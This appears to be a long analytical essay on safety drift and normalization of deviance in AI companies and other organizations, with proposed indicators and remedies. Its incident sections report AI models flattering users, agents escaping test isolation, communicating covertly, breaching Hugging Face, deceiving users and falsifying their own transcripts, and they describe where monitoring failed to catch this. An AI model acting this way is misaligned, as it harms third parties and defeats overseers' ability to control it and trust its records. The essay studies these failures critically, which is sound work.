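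But Rehberger's version of the theory differs from Vaughan's. His "it worked last time" is closer to Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, which Vaughan rejected because NASA's engineers had analysed the damage before accepting it. Rehberger also doesn't trace any one company from a stricter standard to a looser one. A company that sells an agent with a warning attached may have weighed the risk and decided to take it, and Vaughan distinguished that kind of calculation from normalization. His description doesn't fit every relaxed control, either. When Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's approval requests, it justified the change with an experiment that used deliberately planted errors, rather than with a record free of incidents.

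### Four mechanisms and the Boeing 737 MAX

Barkett and colleagues, writing in September 2026, make a more detailed case by looking in AI companies for four mechanisms that researchers have found before other disasters. Production pressure comes from competition between a few companies and between the United States and China. Good benchmark scores, and earlier models that caused no catastrophe, create false assurance from success. Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers work apart from product teams and executives, so the researchers' concerns may not affect a release. Independent oversight is weak because the companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide what the results mean.

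Their main comparison for weak oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX. When Airbus announced a rival aircraft, Boeing modified its 737 instead of designing a replacement. This was faster and cheaper, and it spared airlines the cost of simulator training. But the new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS was originally a minor system for rare situations in which the nose pointed steeply upward. Boeing later gave it more control over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data then caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis on the FAA's behalf, and a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own engineers.

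The gradual expansion of MCAS fits Dekker's account of drift well. It is a less clear example of normalization, because Barkett and colleagues say that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode them. By contrast, Vaughan found that NASA's managers and engineers had together come to accept the O-ring damage.

The comparison with AI companies is also imperfect. Boeing's established regulator had handed over part of its job, but AI companies never had a comparable regulator. Their oversight was weak from the start, so "erosion" is the wrong word for it. "Deviance" is similarly hard to apply because, as Barkett and colleagues point out, an industry without a mature standard tends to treat its current practice as the standard. An outsider can still compare a company's conduct with its earlier promises and practices.

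Barkett and colleagues admit other limits. Engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour from an AI model is a warning or normal. AI companies are also more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing was, and the leading ones employ substantial safety teams. The evidence in the paper, such as the departures of safety researchers, would look much the same if the companies were learning under difficult conditions. The paper makes a reasonable case that the conditions for normalization exist, but whether it has happened depends on what the companies did in particular cases.

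### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the update, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but OpenAI had no release test for it. The company chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and released the update.

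The figures were probably misleading because the trial counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the signals used to train the model. A model that had learned to please users would naturally get good ratings from them.

The decision resembles the one made in the Challenger teleconference, but one overruled concern doesn't show that a group's standard has changed. OpenAI had made five major updates to this model in about a year. It would be normalization of deviance if testers had expressed similar unease about several of them and each uneventful release had made the next warning easier to dismiss. OpenAI's account doesn't describe such a pattern.

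On the public evidence, the release was an ordinary error of judgment, made more likely by a missing test. OpenAI corrected it quickly, starting to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished. It called the release "the wrong call" and promised that behaviour problems could block future releases even when the figures looked good. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), compared OpenAI's later explanation to a good postmortem of a service outage, though he had found its first account short on detail.

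### Anthropic's pause pledge and its missing filters

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023. That version committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a February 2026 rewrite, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

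Anthropic changed its policy openly, and anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what it gave up. NASA's engineers, by contrast, didn't think they were lowering a standard. But an organization can also reduce its safety margin openly. The revision does badly on the timing test that Barkett and colleagues propose, because the new condition refers to competitors. Anthropic could reply that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on, and it has since said that it supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing AI development. That may be a good reason to change the policy, but it isn't evidence that the models have become safer.

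One revision can't show a trend, but if Anthropic loosened the policy again each time a rival moved ahead, the changes would start to look like drift. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy that outsiders can compare with its later practice, though these goals are weaker commitments than a promise to stop.

A risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 disclosed a different kind of failure. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build chemical or biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap began when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, so the protection was missing from the start and didn't erode over time.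 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, says that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, so staff couldn't have come to accept it.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low". A group that was explaining away danger would be less likely to raise its estimate, but NASA also recorded known risks, called them acceptable and kept flying. It would be more informative to know which rating, if any, would make Anthropic stop.

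### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' hacking ability, so it ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that staff had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using such a board in a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. Engineers found that agents had gained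 control of the service. The engineers then rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July the agents reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its own data, and found the connection on 20 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

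OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the early-July outage did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. Staff had therefore twice discovered agents using a message board in about a month without those leaders understanding the problem. This fits structural secrecy well.

Whether it was also normalization depends largely on the reasoning behind the advice of 27 June. If the on-call staff had seen similar episodes and come to accept them as normal agent behavior in hacking tests, their standard had shifted. If they were judging something unfamiliar with little time or information, they made an ordinary error. OpenAI has published the advice but not the reasoning. The restart on 7 July resembles NASA's response to the nozzle-joint damage in 1985, when engineers dealt with a cause they understood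 and left a wider doubt unresolved. But NASA's standard shifted over several years, while OpenAI made its decisions within about six weeks.

There is better evidence of a gradual change in the model than in the staff. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorized communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved in the breach. The training had sometimes rewarded the cheating, which probably encouraged more of it. OpenAI identified this trend only in retrospect, much as Alaska Airlines had no trend data on the wear of its aircraft. OpenAI's software monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

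OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the company's summary says they "should" have. "Should" is the stronger admission, because it implies that staff already had enough information to act.

Independent investigators can't yet determine whether AI developers are normalizing deviance. METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, and the safety organization Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But the investigators' remit did not cover the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. They could describe what the agents did, but the public account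 of what staff knew and decided comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### Intrusions that Anthropic didn't notice

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained access to real computer systems while being tested without their usual cyber safeguards. The models could reach the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured.

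Anthropic told Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, that the first incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from his office. By Anthropic's account, the company started reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Casar's office, which is critical of Anthropic, argues that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions.

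This looks more like a missed warning sign than a normalized one, because nobody could have judged the intrusions acceptable before anyone had found them. Like the claims office that waits for complaints, Anthropic had little reason to trust its apparently clean record from April to July, because it hadn't reviewed the transcripts that contained evidence of the intrusions.

The general danger was already familiar, however. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents knowingly went beyond what their users intended. In 25 of them, the agents also used some deception. METR judged that routine monitoring could catch every listed incident "if applied". METR keeps adding to the list, so it doesn't show exactly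 what the companies knew before the summer. But by the spring they had good reason to look for this behaviour in their own tests, so surprise is a weaker excuse for the gaps in monitoring. Those gaps would be evidence of normalization if staff had discussed such incidents and decided they were a routine part of testing.

### Pauses, disclosures and a withheld model

The companies' response to the incidents is evidence against normalization of deviance. OpenAI published the warnings it had missed in May and June, even though they made the company look worse. It gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and the investigators took no payment. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Forlini points out that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it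 had given the agents.

OpenAI also accepted delays. It paused one type of training for models it planned to release, shut down the model behind most of the attack, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts addresses a problem central to Vaughan's account of Challenger, in which the engineers who opposed the launch had to prove that it was unsafe. OpenAI's staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to continue. The rule's effect will depend largely on which alerts count as severe. NASA lost sight of the trend in foam strikes partly because staff stopped classing them as anomalies.

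Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" that its models could behave this badly. It has added tests that target the behaviour, including a task the model can't complete by permitted means. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned an independent review with METR.

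These are real corrections, but they followed public embarrassment and harm to other organizations. NASA also redesigned its booster joint after Challenger, but that didn't show its earlier standards had been sound. A company that stops before an accident provides better evidence of sound standards.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If the report is accurate, OpenAI gave an unfavourable test more weight than production pressure, whereas in 2025 it had given favourable figures more weight than its testers' judgment. The same month, it paused work with its most capable models after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported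 in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The incident suggests that the August fixes were insufficient, but the pause suggests that the company hadn't come to regard such incidents as normal.

Some people inside the industry are also asking for a slower pace, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 5 October, witnesses from AI companies and recently departed employees spoke about the risks at a New York City Council hearing (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council as local governments take up safety...*, 2026).

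Barkett and colleagues treat the earlier departures of safety researchers as signs that warnings weren't affecting decisions. Public dissent can weaken structural secrecy by carrying warnings to people outside the hierarchy. Before the Challenger disaster, Boisjoly's warnings stayed within Thiokol and NASA. But managers may still ignore public warnings, and a company may become more comfortable with risk when its most worried employees leave.

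### Records that could settle the question

According to The Decoder, METR thinks an independent investigation of such an incident should establish which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether training caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. Those questions are mainly about the models. To tell normalization from error, investigators would also need to know what staff thought before they knew the outcome. Vaughan could find this out because NASA had kept the documents.

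| Decision | Records needed | Would suggest normalization | Would suggest another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases the flattering update | Testers' comments on earlier updates | Staff gave similar concerns less weight each time | Testers had raised no such concerns before |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Drafts and internal arguments | Staff had already come to see missing safeguards as routine | Managers knowingly chose a looser rule because of competition |
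| OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue | Notes from 27 June and the history of similar alerts | Staff had closed similar alerts as expected behaviour | It was the first such alert, or they lacked key facts |
| OpenAI restarts the tests on 7 July | The approval and any list of unresolved risks | The approver knew about the message board and thought it normal | The approver had never heard of it |
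| Anthropic leaves transcripts unreviewed | Monitoring plans and the number of transcripts staff read each month | Review shrank as results stayed good | Nobody had ever planned to review them |

The history of alerts should include those that staff closed with no resulting harm, because investigators who saw only the alerts before the breach couldn't tell whether the June decision was unusual.

Some of these records may survive because of legal action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Investigators would need to be more cautious with the agents' own records. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agents' transcripts and found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale. An investigation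 would therefore also need logs that the agents could not alter.

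## Measuring a shrinking safety margin before an accident

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes as the safety margin shrinks, before an accident happens. Using incident reports this way assumes that small failures become more frequent before a large one. Dekker argues that this assumption is wrong in very safe systems such as Western commercial aviation, where accidents follow normal work.

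Dekker's reason is that people report what strikes them as unusual. The mechanic who last greased the tail assembly on flight 261's aircraft wore a head lamp because he worked in the dark and needed both hands. He always did the job that way, so he had nothing to report. The definition of a lapse also changed. Before 1985, going more than 2,500 flight hours without a wear check could have counted as an incident at Alaska Airlines, but by 1996 the approved interval was about 9,550 hours. Dekker thinks staff would not have reported such things even if they had no fear of punishment.

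Dekker's claim applies only to very safe systems, and few organizations that depend on AI are that safe yet. A claims office whose reviewers correct 16 errors a day can still learn a lot from those errors, and OpenAI had several incidents to learn from before the Hugging Face breach. His argument will matter more as AI systems improve and their visible failures become rare.

### Comparing with a fixed baseline

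If people stop noticing a deviation once it is normal, an indicator has to compare present practice with a fixed earlier baseline, not with last month. Alaska's last two extensions lengthened the wear-check interval by 28% and 49%, but the final interval was almost four times the original 2,500 hours. Similarly, if the claims office's review rate falls by 3% of its value every month, an alarm set to detect a monthly fall of 5% will never sound, even though the rate will have fallen by more than half after two years.

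Dekker gives a reason to distrust fixed baselines. He says that people keep revising rules as they learn about a technology, so any original standard is soon out of date. Alaska's 2,500 hours were stricter than the 3,600 that he says the manufacturer recommended, so some extension was defensible. A baseline can still show how far practice has moved, though not whether the change is dangerous. An office that adopts a new baseline can keep reporting the distance from the old one.

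### Seeded errors at airports and in AI review

An organization can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting a known number of errors in the work they review and counting how many they find. Ordinary records can't show this rate because the total number of errors is unknown. If reviewers find a smaller share of the planted errors than before, and the errors are no harder to find, the reviewers have become less effective, regardless of any change in the AI system.

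Airports already do this routinely. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the system records whether the screener notices it. Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images on average (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

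When 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, they judged about 34% to be unrealistic. In some, the object passed through another item in the bag or lay where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how well screeners detect real threats. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught about 82% of the others, but a real bomb could be harder to find than any of these images. The measure is better for comparisons. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that screeners who do well on projected images also do well in a certification test.

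Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so airports use projected images partly to keep screeners alert. An office that planted errors during only one week a year would measure its reviewers when they were unusually alert. Planting a few errors all year round would test them under their normal working conditions.

In a similar 2025 test by Biro and colleagues, described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. According to epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. That implies a catch rate of about 25% to 35%. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, so asking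 reviewers how confident they feel cannot replace testing them.

Researchers have also planted errors to test AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, while the systems combined found 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a wider range on astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, but two reviewers designed for machine-learning papers found less than 3% of all errors, even in their own field. An organization that changes its AI reviewer therefore needs to measure the catch rate again.

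The share of errors a reviewer catches can change even if the reviewer stays the same. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial drafts that sometimes contained one wrong figure. It caught a third of these errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. A manager who limited lookups to save money could lower the catch rate without changing the model.

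The types of error in a test also matter. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight designs for AI judges on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. The judges picked out the flawed note 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Doctors caught both kinds of error about equally often in a planted-error study that the paper cites. A test containing only added or altered details would therefore overrate an AI reviewer more than a human one.

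A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* therefore distinguishes four outcomes: stopping a bag that contains a threat, clearing a bag that contains a threat, stopping a harmless bag, and clearing a harmless bag. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it is unclear how much useless criticism came with the 71 correct detections.

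Results on planted errors may not carry over to real work. One method in *LLM Judges* flagged 36.9% of notes with a planted omission and 6.2% of clean ones. On real notes from commercial products, it flagged 85.1% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those in which a panel had found nothing wrong. The panel could have missed omissions, so some of these alarms may have been correct. Still, an office that planned its staffing around a 6% false alarm rate could have received more alarms than it could check.

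### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose the claims office's reviewers used to catch 90% of seeded errors and now catch 15 of 20. Their catch rate seems to have fallen to 75%, but 20 errors are too few to be sure. The table gives the 95% interval for several results, roughly the range of true catch rates that could plausibly have produced each one.

| Seeded errors found | Catch rate in the test | 95% interval | Rules out an unchanged 90%? |
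|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 51–91% | No |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 59–87% | Yes |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 65–83% | Yes |
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 76–91% | No |

A test with 100 errors can confirm a fall from 90% to 75%, but confirming a fall to 85% would take nearly 200. The baseline test also needs enough errors for the office to know its starting rate well. If the original 90% came from finding 18 of 20 errors, its confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

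If the office checks 200 decisions a day and one in every 100 is a seeded error, it plants two errors a day and needs 50 working days to collect 100. Planting ten a day would cut that to 10 working days, but reviewers would then see errors more often than usual and might pay more attention.

The intervals also assume that the results are independent. Suppose 20 reviewers get five errors each, and 15 catch all five while the other five catch none. The total is 75 of 100, but if those reviewers are a sample from a staff of hundreds, the result is hardly more informative than 15 of 20. The average also hides the most useful finding, that a quarter of the reviewers caught nothing.

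### Review time, overrides, exceptions and sources

Other indicators need no planted errors, because an office can calculate them from its records. They are cheaper but harder to interpret.

Review time per output is the time between a reviewer opening an item and deciding on it. A sharp fall can show that reviewers have stopped reading. But the average can hide this. If a proper reading takes three minutes, reviewers can still average that by spending five and a half minutes on half their decisions and 30 seconds on the rest. The share of approvals that took less than a minute would show the problem more clearly.

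The time people spend on a task can also fall for good reasons. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, and saving time was part of the purpose. A long review time may only mean that someone left a window open while doing something else.

The approval rate is the share of reviewed outputs that people accept unchanged, and the override rate is the share they change or reject. The approval rate can rise because reviewers become complacent or because the AI improves. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York. Their use of AI drafts rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined the instructions it gave the AI, but this increase is weak evidence of how carefully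 they read the drafts. The override rate can stay flat while safety declines, because a worse model makes more errors and weaker review catches fewer of them. Dividing the override rate by the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch gives a rough estimate of the true error rate, provided that the overrides were correct.

An exception is temporary permission to break a rule, such as letting the AI system pay one type of claim without review while the office is short of staff. Its age is the time since managers first approved it, and its renewal count is the number of times they have extended it. An exception granted for 30 days and renewed 11 times is almost a year old, although every form shows only 30 days. This indicator matches Vaughan's theory most closely because it records how often a group has accepted the same known problem. At NASA, the count for the booster's launch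 constraint would have risen with every flight.

An old exception may be harmless and show only that the rule was too strict. Mistaking a drop in exceptions for an improvement in safety is more dangerous. The number can fall to zero because managers have turned the exceptions into rules, as happened when Alaska Airlines' longer maintenance intervals became the approved ones. A register of exceptions should therefore keep those that became rules, with their original dates.

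Traceability is the share of decisions that someone else can follow back to an original source. The office could pick 50 decisions a month and ask a person from another team to find the document behind the main fact in each, within 15 minutes. If that person succeeds with 41, traceability is 82%. A fall would suggest that layers of AI summaries have cut decision-makers off from the evidence, as happened when the estimate of 31 wrong refusals dropped out of the board paper. Counting decisions with a link attached would be quicker but misleading, because the linked document may not support the decision, or an AI agent may have written the document. The case for this indicator rests on an analogy with structural secrecy at NASA.

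### Working without the AI

Two further indicators directly measure dependence on AI. The first is how long an organization takes to resume its essential work without the AI system. The organization can measure this by switching the system off for a day and timing how long staff take to start deciding urgent cases at the required rate.

Suppose 150 of the 1,000 daily claims are urgent and an assessor can decide 20 claims a day from scratch. Eight trained assessors can just keep up with the urgent ones. If only five remain, 50 urgent claims go undecided each day, and a four-day outage leaves 200 people waiting. A drill that simulates such an outage can reveal that people have left, lost access to old files or forgotten a procedure. The results will look too good if managers announce the drill in advance, choose a quiet day or stop before the backlog builds up.

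Staff who can resume work quickly may no longer do it well. The organization can measure their skill by comparing their current performance without AI with their performance before it adopted AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before their centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

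The study was observational, so nobody assigned patients or doctors at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have mattered. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, but three months of data on either side of the change can't rule out a decline that had already begun. The review treats the result as an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence.

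A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
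|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six of the 13 doctors did worse and five did better. The trial also had weaknesses, since doctors judged polyp size by eye, the mix of patients changed, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

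The Norwegian and Polish results could both reflect a modest loss of skill, though the studies measured different things. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that interval, but its own interval of 0.53 to 0.89 overlaps it.

The timing also differed. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after people stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had no loss to recover from, since AI hadn't improved their results and they may never have relied on it. The Polish comparison is more relevant to an organization preparing for a sudden outage, because staff would have to take over while still used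 to having AI.

AI may help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. An organization that tests performance without AI should therefore report results for new and experienced staff separately. It should also choose the test cases at random, because staff may otherwise save easy cases for the days when they work without AI.

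### Krasnovsky's proposal for tracking shares

An organization that tracks several indicators needs a way to tell whether it is moving toward a limit. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) proposes a method for software, based on Rasmussen's model. The method converts counts of different kinds of activity into shares of the total. It keeps an early reading as a fixed reference and measures both the total distance from it and the most recent movement. It also calculates which declared limit the system would reach first if it kept moving in the same direction.

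Krasnovsky measures distance with the logarithms of ratios between shares. In the claims office, one such ratio would be reviewed decisions divided by unreviewed ones. If the review rate falls from 60% to 50%, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1, and its natural logarithm drops by 0.41. If the rate falls from 20% to 10%, the ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.11, and the logarithm drops by 0.81. Both falls are ten points, but the second counts as twice as large on this measure because it removes half of the remaining reviews.

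Another part of the method separates a change in behaviour from a change in the limit:

change in margin = change in limit − change in measured share

Suppose the office allows at most 85% of decisions to go unreviewed, and the actual share is 80%, so its margin is five points. A year later the share is 83%, but managers have raised the limit to 90%, so the margin is seven points and the office seems safer. The formula shows that the limit rose by five points and practice moved three points closer to the old limit. The same calculation would have revealed Alaska's approved extensions.

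The software tests were encouraging but limited. In each of 250 pairs of runs, Krasnovsky gradually shifted processing power between components in one run and left the other unchanged. A detector that used log-ratios detected the shift earlier than one that used plain shares in 207 pairs, and later in only three. The average gain was about 50 seconds. The log-ratio detector also raised slightly more false alarms, in nine of the unchanged runs compared with six for the other detector.

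Krasnovsky presents the method as a proposal. The paper doesn't measure organizational pressures, connect its limits to actual service failures, or test how well its projections predict what happens. The claims-office figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody knows yet whether the method would warn an office in time.

### When an indicator becomes a target

People change their behaviour when they know someone will judge them by a number. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might learn to look for the visual flaws in projected images instead of for weapons. Their catch rate would then rise while passengers became less safe. Screeners have a reason to do this, because those with low scores may have to stop working until they retrain.

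The other indicators are just as easy to improve without improving safety. Reviewers who must spend a minimum time on each decision can leave it open while they do something else, and those who must meet a quota of overrides can change harmless wording. Managers can close an old exception and open an identical one with a new date. None of this requires dishonesty. A reviewer who has learned to recognize planted errors, for example, may believe he has become better at finding real ones.

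The results are harder to distort when the office tracks both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, because reviewers who reject more outputs to raise the first will also raise the second. It also helps if the people who plant the errors don't manage the reviewers, and if they base new errors on the AI system's recent mistakes. Using recent mistakes keeps the test realistic but makes results harder to compare with the baseline, so the office would need to keep some errors of the original kind in every test.

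Managers can also get used to a bad reading. If the catch rate was 70% for a year and nothing went wrong, a fall to 65% looks small. Writing down the lowest acceptable rate before the first test makes it harder to lower that limit later without anyone noticing.

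## What organizations can do to stop or reverse drift

When managers notice that people have become careless about safety, they often respond with training days and reminders. Rasmussen pointed out that such campaigns work only while they last. He thought it more promising to make the safety boundary visible to the people working near it and to let them practice coping when they get close.

Under the earlier rule for the safety margin, the overconfident claims office settled at a real margin of zero. A campaign that won back one point every year would raise the margin to two points. Once the campaign stopped, the office would lose half the gain within a year and half the remainder in the next. Correcting the overestimate would raise the margin to four points and keep it there as long as the estimate remained accurate. If staff also learned to make up the whole perceived shortfall each year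 instead of half of it, the margin would settle at seven points.

Rasmussen was wary of relying on added safety margin because people adapt to it, as in his examples of radar and anti-lock brakes. Safety then depends on how well people can recover when something goes wrong. An improvement can make accidents more likely if it leaves people less room to recover or makes the loss of control more abrupt. A more accurate AI system could have this effect if the organization responded by keeping fewer people who could take over from it.

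Few organizations that depend on AI know where safe operation ends, so they have to set visible limits and defend them. Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules would be enough, since groups can normalize deviance while following every rule. Each measure below therefore has to change a specific part of how an organization drifts, and each can itself weaken over time.

### Expiring exceptions and the burden of proof

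When an exception has an expiry date, the normal rule returns if nobody acts. For example, if a claims office lets an AI system pay storm claims without review for 30 days, review resumes on day 31 unless someone argues for an extension.

Expiry isn't enough by itself. At NASA, Mulloy's waivers of the booster's launch constraint each covered a single flight, and he signed a new one every time. Each renewal has to be harder to get than the last. For example, the office could let the same manager approve the first extension, require new evidence for the second, and send the third to someone outside the department.

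Reviewing exceptions takes more time as their number grows. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA had 3,233 waivers for potentially catastrophic faults. Renewing each one annually would have meant about 13 decisions every working day, and reviewers at that pace might soon have approved them by habit. An organization with that many exceptions probably can't review them properly until it changes its design or its rules.

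Organizations can also counter drift by shifting the burden of proof to those who want to continue. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, for example, requires staff to pause unless they can show that the alert is false.

A rule that requires work to pause after every severe alert will stop a lot of harmless work, but the losses it prevents can justify this. Suppose a pause costs $10,000 and prevents a loss of $2 million whenever the alert is real. Pausing then saves money if more than one alert in 200 is real. But at a rate of one in 200, there is almost a 50% chance that 150 alerts in a row will be false. After that many false alarms, many staff would want to relax the rule, perhaps by classifying fewer alerts as severe. Recording every downgrade and the reason for it would at least make this visible.

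### Independent safety staff and enough time to work safely

Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report through managers who aren't responsible for release dates, and to have the authority to delay or halt a release. Managers under pressure to ship shouldn't be able to overrule them. The weakness of NASA's safety offices before both shuttle accidents suggests that a separate budget matters as much as a separate reporting line.

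Rasmussen, by contrast, expected that when regulators set goals instead of detailed procedures, safety would become part of ordinary operating decisions and a separate safety organization would become obsolete. The people doing the work know its hazards best, but they are also under production pressure, which in Rasmussen's own model pushes work toward the limits of safe operation. An organization can leave daily safety decisions to these people and give a small independent group the power to stop the work.

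A group with the power to stop work will sometimes stop work that is safe, and it needs experts whom product teams also want to hire. Its power can also become ineffective without being abolished, if managers cut the group's staff or make each stop so unpleasant that nobody orders one.

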